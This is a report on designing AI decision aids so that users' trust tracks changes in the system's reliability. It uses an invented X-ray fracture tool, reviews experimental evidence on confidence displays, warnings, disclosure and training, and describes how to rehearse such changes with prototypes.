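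The trial also needs a stopping rule. The hospital could end the trial as soon as the colleague has sided with the clinician against the tool eight times. This rule will stop about 93% of trials if the tool's accuracy is still 72%, and will mistakenly stop about 3.5% if its accuracy has risen to 91%. These figures assume that the colleague is always right and that the clinician's errors are unrelated to the tool's.

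### From MITRE's general requirements to testable ones

A team can start from the long list of general requirements in McDermott and colleagues' guide. They screened 76 papers, summarised 39 and turned the advice into statements of the form "the automation shall...". Each statement cites its source, which makes it easy to trace but doesn't show that the advice works in every setting. The candidate list takes its three categories (rely on the system, oversee it more closely, don't accept its performance) from the guide's most useful requirement for calibration points, which comes from a single 2014 conference paper. McDermott and colleagues also caution that some requirements contradict each other, because no one system is meant to meet them all.

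The requirement doesn't specify how bad performance has to be before it is unacceptable. For the invented tool, the break-even arithmetic puts the limit at the lower threshold, about 74%, below which clinicians do better alone.

Other general requirements help answer the remaining questions in an entry. The system should tell the operator when its abilities don't match the task and explain why its performance dropped in the past. McDermott and colleagues also want systems to explain individual errors, because users who don't understand an error may abandon a tool that is still useful.

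A team can make these general statements specific by working from the top down, using the interviews to fill in the details of a general requirement, or from the bottom up, starting with the interviews. For example, an interviewee for the Army planning tool said the system should show its confidence in its recommendations. In the resulting user story, a planner asks for confidence levels, along with the data used and an explanation of how the system calculated the levels.

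The reason given in a user story helps developers when they have to compromise, while a requirement is precise enough for a tester to check. The designers of the invented tool write both:

| General requirement | User story (invented) | Testable requirement (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Convey where performance is unacceptable | As a clinician, I want to know that the tool has not read this image, so that I don't mistake a missing mark for an all-clear | When the image file names the portable scanner, the software shall show "Not analysed: portable scanner" in place of a result |
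| Explain past drops in performance | As a clinician who gave up on the tool for portable images, I want to know what has changed, so that I can decide whether to try it again | The update notice shall give the old and new accuracy on portable images, the number of images tested and the suspected cause of the earlier errors |
| Direct attention early enough to intervene | As a clinician, I want to know that an ankle reading needs checking before I sign it, so that I can correct it while the patient is still here | On every ankle image from the usual scanner, the software shall show "Check ankle result" before it allows the clinician to sign |

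For the portable scanner, the requirement is simply to switch the tool off. The clinician no longer has to decide whether to rely on it, but she needs to know that it is off, because if the tool marks fractures and leaves normal images blank, an image it never analysed looks the same as one it has cleared.

To test this requirement, the team could run 50 portable images and 50 from the usual scanner through the software. The message should appear on all the portable images and none of the others. The team should also include some files with no scanner name, which the requirement doesn't cover, and decide what the software should do with them. A tester couldn't check a requirement like "the system shall help clinicians calibrate their trust in portable images" because it doesn't specify what the software should do.

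### Two entries for the X-ray tool

The vendor of the invented tool calls the original version 1 and the update version 2. When the hospital reruns its past cases on version 2, it finds the new ankle errors described earlier. The two entries are as follows:

| Question | The portable scanner, version 1 (invented) | The update to version 2 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | The image comes from the portable scanner | The vendor has replaced version 1 |
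| Which tasks? | All fracture readings on portable images | Better on portable images; worse on ankle images from the usual scanner |
| How much? | 72% correct, against 94% on the usual scanner and 85% for a clinician alone | Portable images: from 72% to 91%. Ankles: from 100% to 83% |
| Why? | Probably the unusual angle, because the patient is lying down; not confirmed | The vendor trained it on more portable images; nobody yet knows why ankles got worse |
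| How sure? | The file names the scanner. The accuracy comes from 50 images, with a 95% interval of 58–83% | The version number is certain. Portable: 200 images, 86–94%. Ankles: 120 images, 76–89% |
| How long? | Until a new version passes the hospital's tests | Until the next version |
| What to do now? | Read the image without the tool | Portable: join the 50-image trial, then check the tool's answers. Ankles: check every answer |
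| What signals the end? | "Version 2" beside the result, and a notice that the trial is open | A new version number, after which both findings need retesting |

The intervals show how firm each instruction can be. For ankles, the whole interval lies between the two thresholds, so checking is the right advice wherever in the interval the tool's true accuracy falls. For portable images under version 1, the evidence clearly rules out following the tool, but it can't settle whether clinicians should read alone or check the tool's answers, because the interval spans the 74% threshold. The designers choose reading alone because it is simpler and lets them switch the tool off. Under version 2, the interval for portable images runs from the checking range into the range where clinicians could follow the tool, so more test images might eventually let them stop checking.

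### What the vendor has to disclose

The hospital can measure accuracy on its own images, but it depends on the vendor to say what data the tool was trained on and what changes are planned. In the European Union, Article 13 of the AI Act will make providers of high-risk AI systems disclose much of this to *deployers*, the organisations that use them. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy deployers can expect, how the provider measured it, and "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on it. This comes close to requiring a list of calibration points, and the wording covers improvements as well as failures.

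Where appropriate, providers must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data. A limit on portable images would fit under the input specifications. The instructions must describe any changes to the system or its performance that the provider had already decided on by the time of the initial conformity assessment. They must also cover human oversight and maintenance, including software updates.

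Instructions that meet these duties could still leave gaps in the hospital's entries. Article 13 doesn't expressly require providers to say how far accuracy falls in each circumstance, how the system compares with the clinicians who use it, or how to tell when a problem is over. The information also goes to the hospital, which then has to get it to the clinician.

These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that medical AI counts as high-risk if an independent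 body has to assess the device, as it does for most medical AI. The amendment removed AI in machinery from the high-risk rules, but Reed Smith notes that medical devices must still comply.

That may change before 2028. The European Commission has proposed reforming the medical device rules in a way that would move these devices to another section of Annex I. According to Osborne Clarke, the Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to them directly. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, for a position that would remove duplicated requirements and have the Commission propose rules tailored to medical AI. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the full Parliament should vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiations with the Council. A hospital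 buying a fracture tool now would do better to put its questions into the contract.

### Who needs which part

Article 13 calls for information that is concise and complete, which is hard to achieve on one screen. An entry can be complete and still concise for each person if they see only the part they need.

The clinician needs the instruction and the condition that triggered it, with the figures available if she wants them. The radiographer needs to know about the portable scanner first, because some patients could go to the usual scanner instead, which avoids the problem. The head of radiology needs the size and likely duration of the change, and the strength of the evidence for it, to decide whether to switch the tool off, who will give second opinions and which past images to re-read. Whoever maintains the software needs the version number, the suspected cause and the images the tool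 misread.

Maintainers may also need help with tasks they rarely perform. McDermott and colleagues give the example of a part that fails only once every ten years and is complicated to remove. The system alerts the maintainer that the fault is rare and prompts them to review the procedure first.

Timing depends on what the person is doing. In another of their examples, an automated assistant immediately alerts an operator who has missed a critical step in a life-critical process, but holds back new sensor information for two minutes until the process is complete. In the invented hospital, the ankle notice has to appear before the clinician signs the reading, but news that the tool has done well in the trial can wait until she has finished her list.

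Notices that are each reasonable can still add up to too many. If the designers wrote notices for 20 independent conditions, each affecting 5% of images, 64% of images would carry at least one. With three such conditions, the share would be 14%. McDermott and colleagues' requirements also support limiting notices, since they include few false alarms and displays that people can scan quickly without doing calculations. The designers have already compared 72% with 85%, so the clinician shouldn't have to do it while a patient waits. She only needs to see "Not analysed: portable scanner".

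Someone also has to remove outdated notices. If that message stays on the screen after version 2 has passed its tests, the hospital will gain nothing from the improvement on portable images.

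## Delivering the information: warnings, confidence displays and training

A clinician at the invented hospital can read a message such as "Check ankle result" and carry on as before. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system gave users a better idea of its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. Designers should therefore judge a delivery method by the decisions people make with it, as well as by what people say about the system.

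Many experiments have tested ways to calibrate trust, but few took place in conditions like those in a hospital. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers on the subject. None of the studies took place in the field, only a few recruited experts, and only two papers concerned medicine. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) divides the methods into those that give people information, those that make them think harder and those that build their skills, and warns that none is guaranteed to work.

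### Showing the system's confidence all the time

If a display continually shows how confident the system is, the user can judge each case separately. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this on 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with a decision aid that helped detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence, updated continually. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

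This is good evidence that a confidence display can improve decisions, because the participants were professionals and were judged on how well they flew. But the display has to be accurate. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with no aid, with a status display that described the icing, or with a command display that told them what to do. Accurate information from either display helped. With inaccurate information, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially when they used the command display.

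Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues measured the same danger with confidence labels in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI 2026). They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw an AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was a script that got half the puzzles right. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label fitted the answer (high confidence and right, or low confidence and wrong), but by only 2 points when the label was the wrong way round. People who started with a wrong answer mostly kept it when the AI's correct answer was labelled low confidence.

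These labels were either perfectly informative or perfectly misleading, which real confidence scores rarely are. Even well-calibrated scores should therefore help by less than 20 points.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, used a milder and more realistic error. Their 126 participants guessed which city a photo showed, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group:

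| Average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (about right) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of ten points in either direction was therefore enough to lose around 40% of the benefit of the advice.

Some researchers have suggested deliberately exaggerating an AI's confidence. Fregosi and colleagues discuss a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which an AI that overstated its confidence sometimes made people more accurate. Fregosi and colleagues warn against relying on this effect where errors are serious, and the puzzle and photo results support their warning. For the invented hospital, it would be safer to calibrate the tool's score separately for each scanner before showing it.

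These experiments show that people respond to confidence that varies from case to case, which is useful when a calibration point affects only some images. None of them included a lasting drop or improvement in AI performance.

### Cues that respond to what the user does

A continuous display leaves it to the user to notice a change. Okamura and Yamada, whose three probabilities supplied the break-even rule, wanted software to step in when the user's own choices suggest misplaced trust. Their detection rule has four steps, which the software repeats for every task:

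1. Estimate the system's reliability, $P_{auto}$, and the user's success rate, $P_{man}$, under current conditions.
2. Observe whether the user relies on the system or works alone.
3. Mark the choice as over-trust if the user relies on the system when $P_{man} > P_{auto}$, or as under-trust if the user works alone when $P_{man} < P_{auto}$.
4. Show a cue if this choice has a mark and at least one of the previous two has the same mark.

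The fourth step keeps the software from reacting to a single odd choice, but it also makes the rule slow to respond when the calibration point occurs only intermittently. Suppose the invented clinician follows the tool on every image, including the portable ones, which are one in five. When she wrongly follows it on a portable image, there is a 36% chance that she did the same on at least one of the previous two images, so she would get no cue about two times in three. The software should count portable images separately.

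Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested the rule in their pothole-inspection game. The drone's reliability was 90% for the first six checkpoints and 50% after a thunderstorm began. All participants could see a reliability indicator throughout. One group got no cue, and the others got one of four cues just after choosing automatic inspection:

| Cue | Manual inspection, good weather | Manual inspection, storm | Correct in the storm |
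|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone with expressive eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

The written message worked best. Only the group that received it inspected by hand reliably more often in the storm than the group with no cue. It also got better at telling damaged roads from sound ones. The differences in plain accuracy could be due to chance, because each group had only 18 to 29 people. Another 78 of the 194 recruits flew off course and ran out of time, so the results describe only people who could handle the game.

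Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message succeeded because it mentioned the user's choice, whereas the triangle and the tone only signalled that something was wrong. A much vaguer message had little effect in *CRiDiT*, where 15 people used a chatbot for hiring, legal or financial tasks. When the software detected over-trust, it told them to verify the output carefully because the system can make mistakes. On its own, this warning left the estimate of the user's trust, which was based mostly on whether they accepted the chatbot's answers, unchanged on 21 of 26 occasions. The study had no comparison group without warnings, but the result suggests that standard disclaimers may do little to reduce over-trust.

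### The same cue for drops and improvements

In a second experiment, Okamura and Yamada tested the written message in both directions. Seventy people inspected 24 checkpoints, and the weather changed after every eight. These are the shares of inspections they did by hand:

| Weather | Cue | First eight | Middle eight | Last eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good | No | 23% | 28% | 26% |
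| Good, storm, good | Yes | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, good, storm | No | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm | Yes | 45% | 22% | 71% |

When a storm followed good weather for the first time, manual inspection rose by 31 points with the cue and by 5 without it. By contrast, people who had started in a storm reacted strongly to the second one even without a cue, perhaps because they had already learned how a storm affected the drone.

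The evidence is weaker for improvements in AI performance. When the first storm cleared, manual inspection fell by 23 points with the cue and 14 without. Only the 23-point fall was statistically reliable, but Okamura and Yamada analysed each group separately and did not test whether the two changes differed. With groups of 14 and 21 people, the 9-point gap could easily be due to chance.

People also had less to gain from adjusting to the improvement, because the drone was far worse than they were in the storm but only slightly better in good weather. Based on the accuracy figures given earlier, raising manual inspection from 28% to 50% in the storm should add about 6 points of accuracy, while reducing it from 32% to 22% in good weather should add half a point. Testing an improvement cue would require a task where ignoring the improvement lowers accuracy more.

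The rule can also flag a sensible choice as over-trust, such as following a slightly worse tool to save time for harder cases. Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying $P_{man}$ by a factor $\gamma$, which is below 1 when the user has good reasons to avoid manual work. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the invented clinician's 85% becomes 68%, which is below the tool's original 72% on portable images, so the software would no longer warn her about following the tool on those images. Somebody would have to decide whether saving that time is worth the errors, and the hospital should not leave that decision to a software setting.

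### Disclosing limitations in advance

A vendor can describe the system's weaknesses before anyone uses it. This is easy to do and needs no live estimate of reliability, but there is only limited evidence that it changes decisions.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested disclosure on 418 members of the British public. Each person saw 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that influenced the assessment. Beforehand, they received one of five introductions. One had no examples, and others showed confident assessments, unconfident assessments or one of each. The fullest introduction also demonstrated that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's answer.

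Seeing confident rather than unconfident examples made no difference. Compared with the introduction that had no examples, the demonstration of limitations affected how well people's ratings of individual assessments matched the AI's performance, but only in some analyses. It had no clear effect on their general trust in the system. People's trust also showed no sign of becoming better calibrated over the 15 cases.

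Ventura and colleagues found that, on average, the set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust in the assessments and the AI's measured performance, while the introduction added about 3%. They conclude that experience matters more than information. But participants never learned the right answers, and part of the 31% may come from how the researchers measured calibration. If everyone had rated their trust at 70% regardless of what they saw, people given a set on which the AI did badly would still have had a larger gap. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

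The participants rated their trust but made no diagnoses, so it is unknown whether the disclosure would have improved diagnosis. The AI's reliability also did not change.

Wischnewski and colleagues describe a more encouraging experiment on automated driving by Khastgir and colleagues, who told people what a vehicle could and couldn't do before they used it. People given this information had fewer accidents in the less capable vehicle, although their reported trust rose for both that vehicle and the more capable one. A designer who looked only at the trust ratings might have concluded that the information had made people overconfident in the less capable vehicle.

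These results suggest that disclosure is most useful when it tells people what to do. A clinician told that the tool doesn't analyse portable images knows to read those herself, but a warning that it "may be less accurate on some images" gives her nothing to act on.

### Announcing a change

Announcements can be used to inform people who already know a system that it has become better or worse. The results of the drone game are discouraging for this method. Participants knew that reliability could vary with the weather. They heard the storm begin, saw the picture darken, and could see the drone's reliability falling on the indicator. Yet in both experiments, people who had begun in good weather and got no further cue barely changed how often they inspected by hand.

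These results are compatible with earlier research, including McGuirl and Sarter's, in which continuous information worked, although Okamura and Yamada say they conflict. Every drone participant had the indicator, so the experiments measured what a cue adds and cannot show that the indicator had no effect. The instructor pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study also had the advantage of seeing from the aircraft's behaviour whether a response was working, whereas the drone participants never found out which inspections were correct.

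In automated driving, the most direct announcement is a *take-over request*, which tells the driver to resume control. In eleven of the papers Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed, people responded to such requests. Taking the wheel promptly is what matters for safety at that moment, but a driver who does so may be no better at judging when the car needs watching. Information about reliability is meant to improve that judgment. In a simulator experiment by Helldin and colleagues, snow, steep climbs and tight turns affected how well the car drove itself. Okamura and Yamada cite this work as evidence that constantly displaying the car's uncertainty helps people maintain appropriate trust.

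No participants in these experiments were told that an update had improved a system. Mehrotra and colleagues summarise the closest evidence, an experiment on a military identification aid. People who knew how reliable the aid was trusted it and relied on it more than people who didn't. Telling people a system's measured reliability may therefore help to overcome unwarranted distrust.

The figure in the hospital's notice should come from testing, and the notice should leave out the vendor's awards. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that a good reputation or a human-like appearance also raises trust, although neither makes a system more reliable.

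### Training before use

Training can go further than disclosure, because people practise what to do when the system fails. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of training in 30 three-person teams flying a simulated drone to photograph targets. In each team, the navigator and photographer were participants. The pilot was supposedly an AI but was really a researcher in another room following a script.

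Ten teams received basic training. Another ten received calibration training, which warned them that the AI pilot was still in development and made mistakes. During their practice, the pilot was slow to respond, and a researcher prompted them to resend the message. The last ten received coordination training, in which the pilot sent and requested information sooner than usual to get teams into the habit of sharing it early.

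Each team then flew five 40-minute missions. The first went without trouble, and the researchers staged two failures in each of the others. In *automation failures*, equipment broke down; for example, the photographer's flight data disappeared. In *autonomy failures*, the AI pilot misunderstood messages or, in a simulated cyberattack, flew towards an enemy location while reporting that it was on course.

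After the last mission, teams given calibration training agreed more strongly with the statement "I trusted the pilot" than either of the other groups. But the groups showed no such difference on a longer questionnaire about the pilot, and the calibration teams performed no better than those with basic training. Coordination training helped teams photograph targets more efficiently and overcome more autonomy failures than basic training did. It made no difference with automation failures, where the researchers had expected it to help.

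One speculative explanation is that teams used to exchanging information early notice sooner when the pilot has misunderstood. With ten teams per group, the result needs to be replicated. Still, it suggests that hospitals could usefully train clinicians in a routine, such as recording their own reading first, as well as telling them that the tool makes mistakes.

All the staged changes were temporary drops in performance. The autonomy failures lasted seven or ten minutes, so teams that kept trusting the pilot were right. High trust after a failure would be a bad sign if the system had become permanently worse.

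### When to warn, and how often

Users forget advance warnings over time. The drivers who read a manual and then used cruise control for two months forgot the limitations they had never encountered while driving. Users therefore need a reminder when a limitation applies, even after good training.

A cue based on the user's behaviour has the opposite problem, because it comes after at least one mistake. In the drone game, it appeared after people had chosen automatic inspection, so it mainly influenced their next choice. That is acceptable in a task with many small decisions, but it would have been useless to the Patriot crews, whose first wrong engagement was fatal. If the software can detect the condition in advance, it should warn the user before the decision, as the hospital's ankle prompt does.

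Behaviour-based cues don't interrupt people who don't need them, and they appear less often if they work. In the first drone experiment, the written message appeared for 48% of participants early in the storm and for 7% at the last checkpoint. The cartoon drone still appeared for 63% at that checkpoint, which means it was interrupting people without changing their behaviour.

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that having to monitor information continually can increase people's workload. It describes Pred-RC, a method that predicts how likely a person is to rely on the system with and without a confidence cue, and uses the prediction to decide when to show one. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, reports on fighter pilots who tried a virtual-reality cockpit in which software flew the dogfight. The pilots found it useful to have an indicator showing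 whether the aircraft was on the offensive or the defensive, but some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The software reassessed the fight several times a second, and the designers learned that they had to slow the display to a speed people could follow.

False alarms also limit how often a system can warn. When alarms keep turning out to be false, people respond to later ones more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*. The drone experiments couldn't show this effect because the researchers controlled the weather and the drone's reliability, so the cue never went off in the wrong conditions. *CRiDiT* was closer to an overactive alarm. By its intended thresholds, users were over- or under-trusting the chatbot on 103 of 144 steps. Seeing a warning most of the time may be one reason they took so little notice.

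Even an accurate cue can look like a false alarm. The invented hospital's ankle prompt is always right about the body part, but the tool still reads five out of six ankles correctly. A clinician who takes the prompt to mean "the tool is probably wrong" will usually find that the tool was right, and may stop checking.

That would be a mistake, because on the earlier figures checking is worth the time whenever the tool gets more than about 8% of readings wrong, and it gets 17% wrong on ankles. The same reasoning applies to the detector whose flags were right 32% of the time. The tool is wrong on about 13% of flagged images and 6% of the rest, so the clinician should check the flagged images and follow the tool on the others, even though most flags are false.

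The designers can reduce the disappointment by putting the error rate in the message, such as "Check ankle result: about 1 in 6 is wrong". She would then expect five correct readings in a row. The designers could also tell her each month how many errors the checks have caught, since she may remember the interruptions better than the corrections.

### Can users trust the cue?

A general objection to all these cues is that they only shift the problem from deciding how far to trust the AI to deciding how far to trust the cue, which can also be wrong.

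Li and colleagues' first experiment supports this. When the AI's stated confidence was too high or too low, only 26% to 29% of participants noticed, and most thought it was about right. They had no independent way to check the score, so when it was wrong, they misjudged the AI too.

In a second experiment, with another 126 people, Li and colleagues tried telling users how good the confidence scores were. During practice, they told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, gave the right answer after every photo, and summarised the AI's overall results. About three-quarters of participants now recognised the error in the confidence scores, but participants also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before. People with the overconfident AI followed less bad advice but rejected more good advice, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.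 Because participants got all three kinds of help together, it isn't clear which of them caused the distrust. It is therefore better to correct a bad score before showing it, because explaining its faults may do as much harm as good.

Some cues are much easier to trust than the AI. For example, a clinician can check the name of the scanner, so she doesn't have to work out when to believe it. The link between the scanner and the AI's accuracy could still be wrong, but the hospital can test that once for everyone.

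The harm from a false cue also depends on the action it prompts. A false cue to look again takes a little of the clinician's time, but a false cue to reject the tool's answer can turn a correct reading into an error. Similarly, wrong information in the icing experiment did the most harm when the display gave pilots commands.

Designers can also reduce over-reliance without a cue. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which requiring people to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's had this effect. Designers don't need to know where the calibration points are to use this method, so it offers some protection against ones that nobody has found. However, it adds time to every case, and a person who reads every image first loses much of the time the tool was meant to save.

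The objection therefore applies most to scores and detectors that estimate the AI's reliability, because they can fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the AI. It applies much less to a cue that presents a plain fact and prompts a check.

### Matching the method to the calibration point

The hypothetical hospital already has on-screen messages, an update notice and a trial of the new version. It adds one cue triggered by behaviour. If a clinician still ignores the tool on portable images after the trial, the software displays a reminder that the tool has improved.

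The table rates the evidence for each method.

| Method | Calibration points it suits | Changes tested | Effect on decisions | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous confidence display | Conditions that vary from case to case | Differences between cases; no lasting change | Better with accurate scores, little or no benefit with misleading ones | Good, including one study of professional pilots |
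| Cue triggered by behaviour | Known conditions in frequently repeated tasks | Drops and improvements | Large shift after a first drop; uncertain after an improvement | Moderate for drops, weak for improvements; two drone games by one team |
| Advance disclosure | Lasting, known limitations | None; the system stayed the same | Fewer accidents in one driving study; otherwise mostly trust ratings | Weak |
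| Notice of a change | Updates, recoveries, and drift that monitoring has detected | Drops and improvements in the drone games | Little response to a first drop without a further cue | Weak, and untested for software updates |
| Training | Rare failures that need a practised response | Temporary drops | Coordination training helped; warnings about the AI changed only reported trust | Weak; one study of 30 teams |

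## Rehearsing calibration points in prototype scenarios

No clinician at the invented hospital has yet used the new messages and notices while reading X-rays, so the specification contains only what the designers thought clinicians would need. To find out what is missing, the designers can simulate the calibration points before the tool goes live, watch someone work through them and note what that person asks for.

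*The machine as a partner* describes MOHICAN, a fighter cockpit project in which three fighter pilots flew simulated missions with a virtual assistant. The researchers had first worked out with expert pilots which tasks each mission involved. After the first round of simulations, they compared those tasks with what the pilots had done and found that the assistant needed to remind pilots of the safe altitude and heading. They added the reminder to the next version.

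### Writing the scenario

The team starts with the points on its shortlist with the most serious consequences. The scenario for each point needs a period in which the tool performs steadily, a change at a fixed moment, and a recovery. The participant forms habits during the steady period, and the change tests them. Fixing the moment of the change lets the designers compare how different people react to the same event. The recovery shows whether people go back to relying on the tool when they should.

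The steady stretch has to be long enough for people to learn how accurate the tool is. At the slower learning rate used earlier, a clinician needs about 27 images to close three-quarters of the gap between her first guess and the tool's true accuracy, so 30 images is a reasonable minimum. The designers should also show every participant the same number of errors. If they drew 30 images at random for each participant and the tool was right 94% of the time, about 16% of participants would see no errors and 10% would see four or more. These two groups would trust the tool to different degrees before its accuracy had changed.

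When a scenario is vague, each team member imagines something different. Valentine's (2020) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Design for Calibrated Trust For Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles*, offers a toolkit that helps with this. Interviews with 16 mobility experts, described in *Designing for calibrated trust*, had identified a lack of clear communication between stakeholders as one of the main obstacles.

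The toolkit's *scenario sheet* describes a single manoeuvre. For example, Valentine treats pulling out of a driveway and merging into traffic as separate tasks. The team draws the scene, then records the weather, the road and its signs, the driver, any passengers or distractions, and what the vehicle can do by itself.

The team then fills in a *user decision matrix* of 12 boxes. Its four columns cover what the driver perceives, what they understand from it, what they predict and do, and how they adapt by looking for more information. Its three rows cover other road users, the surroundings and the driver's own vehicle. To study a calibration point, the team changes one detail of the scene, such as the weather, fills in a second matrix and compares the two.

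For the invented hospital, the rows could be colleagues, the image and the tool. This is the tool's row for a portable image before and after the update:

| Version (invented) | Perceive | Understand | Predict and perform | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Not analysed: portable scanner" | The tool hasn't read this image | Reads it alone | Asks a colleague if unsure |
| 2 | A result, with "Version 2" beside it | ? | Ignores the result, as before | Looks for a reason to change |

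The designers can't fill in the box with the question mark because "Version 2" means nothing to a clinician who missed the update notice. They found this gap without building anything, and could fix it by linking the version number to the notice. But the other boxes contain only their guesses about what clinicians will think and do, which they still have to test.

### Runs with no change, and a price for errors

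Some participants should go through the whole session without any change. If eight out of ten clinicians look twice at image 31 when it comes from the portable scanner, but six out of ten also do so when nothing has changed, most of the caution has some other cause. The clinicians may be getting tired, or may suspect that a test is bound to contain a trick.

Mistakes and time should also cost the participant something. In a rehearsal, no patient goes home with a broken bone and no queue builds up outside. Checking is then free, which changes the best choice. On the earlier figures, a clinician who checks the tool's answers gets a share $0.60 + 0.38r$ of images right when the tool's reliability is $r$. If $c$ is the cost of the time that checking takes, she should follow the tool without checking when

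$$r > \frac{0.60 - c}{0.62}.$$

At work, where the burden of checking is equivalent to losing 3 percentage points of accuracy, this threshold is about 92%. In a rehearsal without that burden, it rises to about 97%, so a sensible participant would check every image, including those from the usual scanner. The designers might then conclude that nobody over-trusts the tool.

A prototype test can restore the real trade-off by paying participants 100 points for each correct reading, deducting 3 for each check and converting the points into money. This can't reproduce the feeling of being responsible for a patient, but it does give people a reason to rely on the tool when it is good enough.

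### Choosing the fidelity

*Fidelity* is how closely a prototype resembles the finished system. More realistic prototypes cost more to build and change, so it makes sense to find the obvious gaps with drawings first.

| Prototype | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Storyboard, a series of drawings of the screen | Confusing words; questions nobody has answered, such as who gives second opinions | Whether a busy person would notice the message |
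| Clickable mock-up | Whether people can find and understand a notice, and where they look for more | How people's reliance changes as they see the tool succeed and fail |
| Wizard-of-Oz prototype, in which a hidden person or script plays the AI | What people do when an error occurs at a chosen moment, even if the AI doesn't exist yet | Where and how often the real AI will fail |
| Simulator | How time pressure and competing tasks affect people's reactions | Habits that take months to form, and failures nobody thought to program |
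| Replay of real model outputs | How people react to the model's own errors, including strange ones | How the model would respond to a user's new question, or how a future version will behave |

A prototype's fidelity also limits what designers can measure. *Human Machine Teaming Elements of AI-enabled Course of Action Wargaming* (Dominguez, McDermott and Brown, 2020) recommends asking people about their intentions when only an early mock-up exists, such as how often they would monitor the system. Designers need a working prototype to measure how often people accept the system's output and whether they are right to. For example, a mock-up can show designers whether a clinician understands "Check ankle result", but not whether she will check the ankle on a busy afternoon.

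A team can combine several levels. MOHICAN used an existing flight simulator with a working virtual assistant, while researchers used the Wizard-of-Oz technique to simulate some of the voice functions and other roles, such as command staff.

### Pausing, watching and revising

When the AI's performance changes, the designers can pause the session and ask the participant what they think is happening. Dominguez and colleagues suggest two interview questions that also work well here: in which situations does the system perform worse, and in which does it excel? If a clinician can't answer the second question after an update, she hasn't learned about the improvement from the notice.

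A pause also signals to participants that something important has happened, so designers should pause at uneventful moments too and run some sessions without pauses. They can use the paused sessions to learn what participants understand and the uninterrupted ones to see what participants do without prompting.

The observer should write down every question the participant asks, where she looks for an answer and what she does next. MOHICAN's researchers recorded eye movements, heart rate and video, but a screen recording and an attentive observer would be enough for most hospital software. If a clinician scrolls back to an earlier image after seeing a message about the portable scanner, she may be wondering whether the tool misread that one too.

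Some needs come up only when people look back on the whole session. McDermott and colleagues wrote a *heuristic evaluation* for this, a set of questions about a system's strengths and weaknesses on each of their themes, such as observability and directability. They tried it in July 2017 on Advanced IMPACT, a prototype that lets an operator direct several unmanned vehicles by calling "plays", as a sports coach might.

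The evaluators found several features worth keeping, including a progress bar that showed what the software was working on and the ability to quickly pause or cancel a play. They also found gaps. Some plays started automatically and appeared in the list, leaving operators to investigate why. The software also didn't explain why it couldn't meet some of an operator's preferences. If a vehicle's sensor failed, the vehicle carried on until the operator noticed.

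The sensor failure is a calibration point, but the operator gets no cue that it has happened. McDermott and colleagues listed it under adaptability and suggested that in future the software could step in and notify the operator. Even if the software can't fix the problem, it should report the failure so the operator knows not to rely on that vehicle's observations.

The trial also led McDermott and colleagues to recommend an interview instead of the questionnaire they had designed. People's written answers became shorter and less useful as they went on, whereas an interviewer can follow up an interesting remark. In either format, people can comment only on what happened while they were using the system. If no sensor had failed, they could easily have left the gap unmentioned, so the scenario has to include the calibration points that the designers want to hear about.

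A few participants are enough to find common needs. If half of all clinicians would misunderstand a message, a rehearsal with five of them has a 97% chance of including at least one who does. If only one in ten would, the chance falls to 41%.

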